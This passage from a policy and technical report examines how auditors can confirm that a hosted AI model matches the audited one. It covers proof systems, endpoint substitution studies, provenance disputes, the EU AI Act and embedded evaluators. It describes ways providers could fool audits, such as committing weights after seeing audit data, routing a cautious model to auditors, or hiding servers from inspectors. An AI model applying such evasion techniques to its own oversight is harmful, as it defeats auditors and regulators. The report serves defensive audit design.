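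Song's main setting takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the work of reading the prompt, the work of generating the answer, and the token choices. If at least half of a pool is faulty, all 105 samples miss the faults with a probability of at most $(1-0.5)^{105}=2^{-105}$. A dishonest provider could keep altering its record and retrying until the samples missed the faults, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is still only about $2^{64}\times2^{-105}=2^{-41}$, or one in two trillion.

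But a provider can pass every time if slightly less than half of each pool is faulty. Song argues that most realistic shortcuts exceed this threshold, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes all the work for that answer faulty. Half is a very loose threshold for a safety audit, because changing a few tokens at the start of an answer can turn a refusal into compliance. Song says the system doesn't protect against such small changes. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

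A valid proof also doesn't show that the provider carried out the declared amount of computation.

Within these limits, in a smaller trial with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof from the 0.6-billion-weight model Qwen3-0.6B and rejected 13 dishonest variants. These included answers from 4-bit weights and from a changed hidden prompt, so the system can detect cases B and E.

The table compares the measured costs. The hardware differs, and so does the strength of the guarantee.

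| Method and model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Random path, Llama-2-7B | 0.006 s to commit | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s |
| NanoZK, one block of width 128 | 94 s | 5.7 kB | about 1.8 s |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |
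| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | 273 s | 8.4 MB | 7.2 s |

The version with 153 samples relies on the client to supply a random seed after the provider has committed to its record. This version took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The Qwen3-4B result shows that the software can handle a larger model, but six samples are far too few for a real guarantee. With two samples per pool, a pool that is half faulty would escape detection a quarter of the time. For a model with 30 billion weights, Song has proved only one component of the computation, not a full answer.

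Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them, so that proving takes less compute in total than serving. The provider would still have to record the computation for every answer, which slowed Qwen3-4B by 1% to 13%.

### From the committed model to the audited model

A proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but those weights may not be the audited model's. A provider could let the auditor test a cautious model and publish a commitment to a different one. Every later proof would still be valid, but it would not be evidence about the model that passed the audit.

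If the auditor has the weights, closing this gap is simple. The provider reveals $\rho$ to the auditor, who recomputes the commitment from the audited files and signs it together with the findings. If the provider keeps its weights secret, it has to prove the audit results against the same commitment that users will rely on later. Luck and colleagues published a protocol template for this in July 2026:

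1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws fresh examples at random from the population that the finding is about, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on these examples.

The provider must commit to its weights before it learns the audit data, because otherwise the certified score may not hold on fresh data. Luck and colleagues certified a model as over 99% accurate although it was less than 30% accurate on new examples from the same source. The cryptography worked correctly and the provider didn't switch models, but it had known the audit data before it committed.

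Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, but the flaw lies in the order of the steps, not the type of model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of them allowed public test data or didn't specify when the provider had to commit. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for a certificate, and so is a private test set the provider has seen in an earlier audit.

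The template also shows how many examples an auditor needs. Let $t$ be the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ a margin for chance. The model passes if its measured error rate on $n$ examples is at most $t+\delta$. The probability of failing a model whose true error rate is at most $t$, or of passing one whose true error rate is above $t+2\delta$, is in each case no more than

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

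With $t=5\%$, $\delta=2\%$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.07%. A pass is then strong evidence that the true error rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. At zkLLM's speed for Llama-2-7B, proving 10,000 answers would take one graphics processor about 45 days. A provider could spread the work over many processors, and it has to produce these proofs only once per audit.

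A random sample can't rule out a secret trigger. To rule one out, an auditor has to examine the weights, and can then compute the commitment directly from them.

### If the underlying cryptography fails

Wang and Song both assume, without proof, that the cryptographic components of their systems are secure. NanoZK and the random-path method use the hash function SHA-256. If a dishonest provider could construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, it could prepare two sets of weights that share a commitment, submit one for the audit and prove its answers with the other. NanoZK also relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. A provider that could solve it quickly could join layers whose numbers don't match.

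FlashProve-Next uses Poseidon2, a hash function that takes little compute inside a proof, for its weights and records, and BLAKE3 or SHA-3 elsewhere. Song assumes that Poseidon2's core operation behaves like an ideal random one. Many of Song's security arguments have computer-checked proofs, but these proofs assume the hash functions are secure and would offer no protection if one failed.

An auditor who publishes a file hash can easily reduce the risk of forgery by publishing a second hash from an unrelated function, so that a forger has to defeat both. Replacing the hash function inside a proof system takes more work. The provider has to commit to its weights again, and the auditor has to check the new commitment against the audited files, because the old commitment may no longer be reliable evidence of which weights the provider committed to.

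## What checks of live services and provenance disputes have found

Few providers offer attestations or proofs, so most of what outsiders know about commercial services comes from sending them questions and comparing the answers. Depending on the study, between 4% and 46% of the tested services didn't match the model they were supposed to run. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the studies counted as a mismatch.

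### Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model, using Model Equality Testing, which compares a service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed.

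With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 31 honest endpoints should produce less than one failure on average, so nearly all of these differences were probably real. Their causes were mostly not established. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but this doesn't show that Perplexity ran another model. Its answers were less varied than the reference copy's. For example, three sample continuations of a passage about a book all gave the same made-up publisher and year. The right weights could produce the same pattern at a lower sampling temperature.

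Three of the eleven endpoints passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding or general instructions. Gao and colleagues gave these extra prompts only to the two smaller models, so endpoints serving the larger models had fewer chances to fail.

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. Together disclosed at the time that it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. Since the test rarely detects 8-bit copies, the audit might have looked much the same if every endpoint that passed had been running one. (One of the paper's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

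The reference copy can also use the wrong chat template. The standard template for Llama 3.1 adds the current date to every prompt. Gao and colleagues noticed that the services' token counts matched the older Llama 3 template, not this one, so they used the older one for their reference copy. By October 2024, Together had switched to the template with the date. An auditor who kept the old reference could have mistaken the switch for a change of model.

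### Resellers of closed models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. From September to December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services using LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of questions and picks the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap picked a different model from the one advertised.

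The eleven cases may not all be fraud. In seven of them, LLMmap picked another model from the same developer. It identified one supposed GPT-5-mini as GPT-5, which costs more, so a reseller would have had little reason to make that substitution. The other four are more suspicious. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat resembled Gemma-2-9B.

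Other evidence sometimes conflicted with LLMmap's results. The two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model with 9 billion weights is unlikely to come that close, so either LLMmap was wrong or the resellers sent different questions to different models.

LLMmap recognized Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut short. That would change the model's settings rather than its weights, but it would still invalidate any audit finding about medical advice. Under one attack designed to get around refusals, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers'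 versions about 0.67, so a researcher who tested through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutes, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At these error rates, 11 mismatches among 24 endpoints can't all be false alarms. But the three resellers were chosen for their popularity and range of models, so the share of mismatches may not apply to the other 14 resellers.

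### Open models on a public marketplace

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), the most recent large audit, found far fewer mismatches. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints offering 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions, such as "Name a bird", four times and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve.

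One of the four exceptions was a clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked only 91st among the 94 candidates. When asked for its name, the endpoint gave Gemma 4 in two of three answers. The billing also matched Gemma 4, which splits text into tokens differently from Maverick. For three test messages, the endpoint and Gemma 4's own hosts charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, while Maverick's other hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21.

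Parikh informed the host and OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records the next day, and by 20 October the endpoint was gone from the marketplace. Customers who hadn't chosen a host could also have received the host's answers. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick came back with Gemma's token counts. This is case D, in which another model answers some of the requests.

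An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2, but the explanation is probably innocent, since three other hosts' versions of K2.5 did the same when Parikh switched off their reasoning. The last two exceptions are unresolved. One was Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers were closest to those of a newer Mistral model on two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the old name, or a fixed 12-token addition to every prompt may have changed the answers.

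Token counts also revealed hidden text in services that were running the right model. For a one-line question, Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7, compared with 12 on GPT-4o. Most of the surplus came from stored text that was the same on every call, though Parikh couldn't see what it said or whether OpenRouter or the developer had added it. A scan by Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentProv, found that 44% of 75 open-model endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official chat template, some because of added system prompts. Case E, in which the weights are the same but the hidden prompt is different, may therefore be much more common than a different model. However, token counts can miss such additions. Five models in Parikh's study gave the current date even though the billed tokens didn't include it.

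### Why the shares differ so much

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama endpoints, 2024 | Compare answers with the published weights | 11 differed (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 reseller endpoints, 2025 | Find the most similar known model | 11 mismatched (46%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 75 open-model endpoints, 2026 | Compare token counts with the official template | 44% departed from it |
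| Parikh | 96 open-model endpoints, 2026 | Find the most similar known model | 4 mismatched (4%) |

Parikh's low figure doesn't show that hosts had improved since 2024, because the test was easier to pass. An altered copy passes if it still resembles the claimed model more than any other. When Parikh instead compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed significantly, and 18 of those 22 had passed the identity test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a more sensitive test, which prompts models for random digits and sequences. According to Parikh, it could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. Whether it detects quantization depends on the model and the prompts.

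Testing a service's answers can't explain what causes such differences. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out that text alone cannot show which component changed, or whether anyone changed it on purpose. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, fine-tuning, watermarks, safety layers, rewritten prompts and internal routing as possible causes, and does not claim that two services with the same model name run the same weights.

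Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, measured seven routes to hosted DeepSeek models. A route's average deviation from the reference was barely related to its accuracy on difficult science questions. Routes with occasional extreme deviations did worse on long computer tasks, perhaps because a task with many steps is more likely to reach a bad server, but seven routes are too few to establish this. Developers can also test directly whether a host's version still works properly. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks other companies' deployments of the Kimi models.

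None of these studies can estimate how much substitution goes undetected. Their tests miss a provider that recognizes test questions and sends them to the right model, or one whose change is too small to detect. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reseller can switch models after passing a test. Four of the 17 services they identified had shut down by the time they published.

### A different Maverick in a public ranking

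In an earlier dispute over the identity of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta itself had supplied LMArena with a different version from the one it released. LMArena publicly ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which placed second. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and developers who downloaded the released weights noticed that their copy wrote quite differently from the long, emoji-filled answers on LMArena.

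LMArena settled the matter within days. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described the entry as a chat-optimized version it had experimented with. When LMArena ranked the released model, it placed around 32nd.

The label, the style of the answers and the new ranking all indicated that the ranked model differed from the released one. No statistical test was needed because Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. Without the released weights, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the ranked model with.

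### Faults that changed answers without changing the model

In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had degraded its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could make the software leave out likely tokens when choosing the next one.

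Users' complaints suggested a problem, and Anthropic's engineers found the causes by examining their own systems. The company's regular evaluations had not shown the problem clearly, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders couldn't have confirmed this from Claude's answers, since deliberate cost-cutting might have produced similar ones.

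An auditor would have had trouble finding the routing fault early. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, 50 random questions would have had only a 33% chance of reaching an affected server, and the auditor would still have had to recognize the misrouted answer. Checking the file hash wouldn't have revealed the compiler fault, because the software could choose the wrong tokens even with the correct weights. Replaying answers with their seeds might have exposed it if the reference copy didn't have the same fault.

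### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Disputes over copied weights concern a model's origin rather than its deployment, but they show how well the same kinds of evidence withstand a response from the accused. In May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Other developers soon noticed that, apart from some changed names, its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a team linked to Tsinghua University.

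The Llama3-V team said at first that it had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer. The MiniCPM team then asked both models to read rare ancient Chinese characters from images that it had collected and labelled itself and hadn't published. Llama3-V could read them too and made similar mistakes. This knowledge of unpublished data is harder to explain by coincidence than similar answers to ordinary questions. As Zhang and Goldstein note, such questions are much less useful for tracing a model's origin, because unrelated models often give nearly identical answers.

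The two students apologized in early June, said the third developer had written the code, and withdrew the model. The code and the answers had agreed, but the apology and withdrawal ended the dispute.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE has not ended this way. Huawei released the model's weights at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published a weight fingerprint that tracks how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu's fingerprint and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by enlarging Qwen and training it further.

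Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that its team had developed and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some components used open-source code from other models, and said that the team had followed the licences and kept the copyright notices. Shared code would not explain similar weights.

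Zhang and Goldstein measured the fingerprint's accuracy at 99.6% on the known cases in LeaFBench, but they note that this benchmark contains no enlarged models, and the dispute is over whether one model was enlarged from another. The similar comparison in *Spectral Signatures* gave two separately trained Llama models a score of 0.92, so a correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate but not proof of copying. In early 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

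Huawei could provide much stronger evidence by showing an independent examiner the model's random starting weights and copies saved during training, with the records needed to repeat some of the steps between them.

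## Inspection, records and legal duties

Only the provider has a model's saved copies, training records and server logs. Outsiders can see them if the provider agrees or if the law lets them demand access. Regulators in the EU can already ask a provider which model it is running, but neither the EU AI Act nor the US laws described below require the provider to prove that the deployed model is the one that was assessed.

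### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or policing.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

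No article of the Act requires the provider to show that the interface it opens for the Commission leads to the model the public uses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed, for fairness audits, that a provider can connect a better-behaved model to an auditor's interface. The Commission could reduce this risk by using Article 91 to ask for the hashes of the deployed files and the settings they run with. If the Commission discovers that the provider intentionally or negligently gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

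Providers of high-risk systems have more duties to identify what they supply. Their technical documentation must name the system's version, explain how it relates to earlier versions and describe the changes made over its lifetime. Their declaration of conformity must include an unambiguous reference that makes the system traceable. The system must also log events automatically. (These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them, for most uses until December 2027.)

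A name and version number appear to be enough to meet all these requirements. The Act doesn't require a hash of the weights, and the general logging duty doesn't require each entry to show which weights produced an answer. Facchini found that a model can change while keeping its name, so a version label is weak evidence unless someone links it to a file.

National authorities have stronger powers over high-risk systems. The EU's general product rules, which the AI Act adopts, let them inspect premises without notice and acquire products under a cover identity. With a hosted system, inspectors under a cover identity could collect answers through ordinary accounts and compare them with the audited model's. Notified bodies, the independent organizations that certify some systems, can get access to a trained model and its weights, but only when other means have proved insufficient. For most high-risk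 uses, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

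### US commitments and state law

In September 2026, leading US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledge to hire auditors doesn't settle whether they may compare the model on the production servers with the one they tested. The control standards could settle this, for instance by requiring companies to log the file hashes of every release.

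California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. These large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

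The Californian law doesn't require evidence that the deployed version matches the assessed one. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, much less than the EU's maximum.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to linking an audit to a particular tool. It requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use, and employers must publish the results with the audited tool's "distribution date". The city's rules define this as the date the employer began using that tool. If the vendor later updates the model behind it, the published date may stay the same.

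### What evaluators inside the laboratories can see

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic explains that these evaluators can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They could therefore ask which model is in use and check for themselves.

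Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on the company's equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions of sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

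OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's examples of what the assessors may receive, depending on the assessment: saved versions of models (checkpoints), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with staff. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so public deployment is not their main focus.

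| Evaluators | Access to models | Access to records and settings of the public service |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Depends on what those teams can see |
| METR at OpenAI | Can sample checkpoints from one large training run | Not among the listed items; monitoring records cover that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Not among the listed items; the work covers internal use |
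| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Not among the listed items; transcripts come from training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the internals of models | Not among the listed items |

A checkpoint contains a model's weights, but an evaluator who may only sample from it can't necessarily hash or copy the file. Access to a checkpoint also doesn't show that the public servers run it. OpenAI's list isn't exhaustive, and source code could include some of the serving software, but none of the announced assessments is meant to check whether the deployed model is the one assessed.

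The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

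Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This right to disclose refusals would be valuable in a deployment check, because a refusal to show the production servers is informative.

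Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Redaction should be less of a problem for a deployment check, because the evaluator could publish a hash and state that the production files match it without revealing the weights or how the company trained them.

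### What an inspector can add to technical tests

A technical test compares the deployed model with a reference, and an inspector can make sure that the reference still exists. The auditor could hold a copy of the audited model, but a copy of a leading model is an attractive target for thieves. It could leave an encrypted copy with a third party and split the key so that nobody can open the file alone. Or it could keep only a hash and have the provider store the file. The provider can then destroy the evidence by deleting the file, because nobody can run output tests on a hash.

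Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, certificates and similar papers for ten years, but it doesn't list the model's weights. An audit contract should therefore require the provider to keep every audited version, along with the tokenizer, hidden prompts and serving software needed to run it, for as long as the provider advertises the findings.

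Change logs can show what happened between two tests. If an engineer moved 10% of traffic to a 4-bit file, for example, a useful entry would record the change, when it happened, the file's hash, the hidden prompt, the routing rule and who approved it. The auditor can then check the entries against the machines. If 5% of the servers run an unapproved model, inspecting 59 servers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. File hashes can distinguish two models even when their answers to test questions are too similar to tell them apart.

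Interviews can reveal why a model changed, which its answers alone can't. In September 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced degraded answers to three faults, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers. An outsider who saw only the answers couldn't have told these faults from deliberate cost-cutting, but the engineers could have explained the cause.

An inspector can also require notice before an update. When a notified body has certified a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, the provider must tell that body about intended changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the changes need a new assessment. For a hosted model, notice also lets the auditor run the old and new versions side by side before the provider retires the old one.

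Penalties for false statements are useful when substitution is rare. A provider that uses a different model for one answer in 10,000 will pass almost any test of its outputs, but a single internal message or witness can expose it. Few employees would sign a false declaration for a small saving if they were personally liable.

### Where inspection depends on the provider's honesty

The provider writes the change log and supplies the list of servers, so it can leave out the machines that run a cheaper model. It can also load the approved files before an announced visit and replace them afterwards. Unannounced visits make this harder only if inspectors know about every data centre, including rented ones.

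An auditor could test the records independently by sending questions through ordinary accounts and noting the times. It could then replay the answers on the reference copy with the settings logged for those times. If the replay doesn't reproduce the answers, either the log is wrong or it leaves out something about the service. Attestation could replace some of the provider's entries with statements signed by a chip. Schnabl and colleagues point out that audits currently rely on contracts or manual processes.

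Interviews work only if employees can speak freely. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list, according to MPR News. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. California protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, but its main protections for AI workers cover people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who only loads models onto servers might not qualify.

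The provider can also end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and has close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic published its terms a month later, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, funding and independence.

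### Which changes should require a new audit

An auditor could ask to be notified of every change to the files and settings it examined, and then decide how much to retest. The decision to notify should be separate from the decision to retest, because a changed hash can trigger a notice automatically, but judging whether the change matters requires the audit findings.

| Case | Reasonable response |
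|---|---|
| A: reordered neurons | Record the change and check that it preserves the function; no new audit |
| B: quantized copy | Repeat the tests whose results were close to a limit |
| C: copy that refuses less | Repeat the safety audit before deployment |
| D: another model answers some requests | Audit the other model and the routing rule |
| E: different hidden prompt | No new audit if the prompt follows a rule that the auditor tested; otherwise repeat the affected tests |

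The EU's definition of a substantial modification would probably lead to similar results for high-risk systems, because it depends on whether the change affects compliance. Its weakness is that the provider usually makes that judgment first. A provider can also list quantization among its planned changes, which is fair if the original assessment included the quantized version. But listing a change in advance doesn't show that it is harmless.

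Auditors shouldn't use the computing power spent on modifying a model to decide whether to test it again. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power for a different purpose, which is to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one and bears the legal duties. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so case C would fall far below the threshold.

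Small changes can also add up. Suppose an audited model has a gap of 0.03 between men's and women's selection rates, the limit is 0.05, and each update adds 0.005. No single update looks important, but the fifth brings the gap to 0.055. The auditor should compare each version with the audited one, not just with its predecessor.

Waiting for approval of every new prompt would be impractical for providers that update often. They could agree in advance on a list of permitted settings, like the deployment contract that Lu and colleagues tested, and have the auditor examine the most extreme ones. The list should also cover the tools and software around the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, warns that testing only the model can miss the effect of this software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

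Gambling regulators have long compared installed software with an approved version. In Nevada, manufacturers need approval for a slot machine's software and for later modifications, and state agents can check machines on the casino floor. GLI-11, a technical standard that many other regulators use, requires a machine to let an outside device verify its program. Inspectors typically compute a hash of the program and compare it with the approved one. This works well because the program rarely changes and sits in a cabinet that the inspector can open. An AI provider may change a prompt or routing rule several times a day, spread a model over thousands of servers, and give different customers different variants. An inspector who finds the approved file on one server learns little about where the next request will go. A regulator of AI services could likewise keep a list of approved versions and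 make unannounced checks, but it would also need a record of which version and settings were used to answer each request.

### A taxonomy of controls on running models

In a September 2026 paper, Ansari classified 20 methods of "inference-time governance", meaning ways to govern AI models while they run. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, for example through attestation or zero-knowledge proofs. Seven enforce limits, for example by filtering answers or shutting down a deployment. Existing rules that apply above a training-compute threshold, including the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, attach no duty to running a model.

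At least one major company already runs the underlying technology for 15 of the 20 controls, though the complete control may not be ready. For example, companies can report the results of capability tests, but none of the vendors in the survey signs the results cryptographically, so a reader has to trust the company's word about which model was tested. Some vendors sign a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognize it later, but outsiders can't use these signatures to prove which weights produced an answer.

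The methods that check a model's identity most directly are further from use. Ansari rates both zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-backed certificates for each answer as needing roughly five to ten more years of research. Song's FlashProve-Next appeared after this rating, but it has so far proved complete answers only from small models.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. The threats from deployers include "lying about deployed model identity". Ansari rated attestation adequate against two of the 12, partly effective against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to the other three.

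One researcher judged none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer, though this does not prove that such a deployer can always cheat. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, but only their readiness ratings, and agreed exactly on five. The finding is still plausible, and it matters most for international agreements, in which the party under inspection may be a government. A regulator can fine a company or send inspectors to its data centre, but a government that deploys its own model may control the data centre, the inspectors' access and the employees who might otherwise report a substitution.
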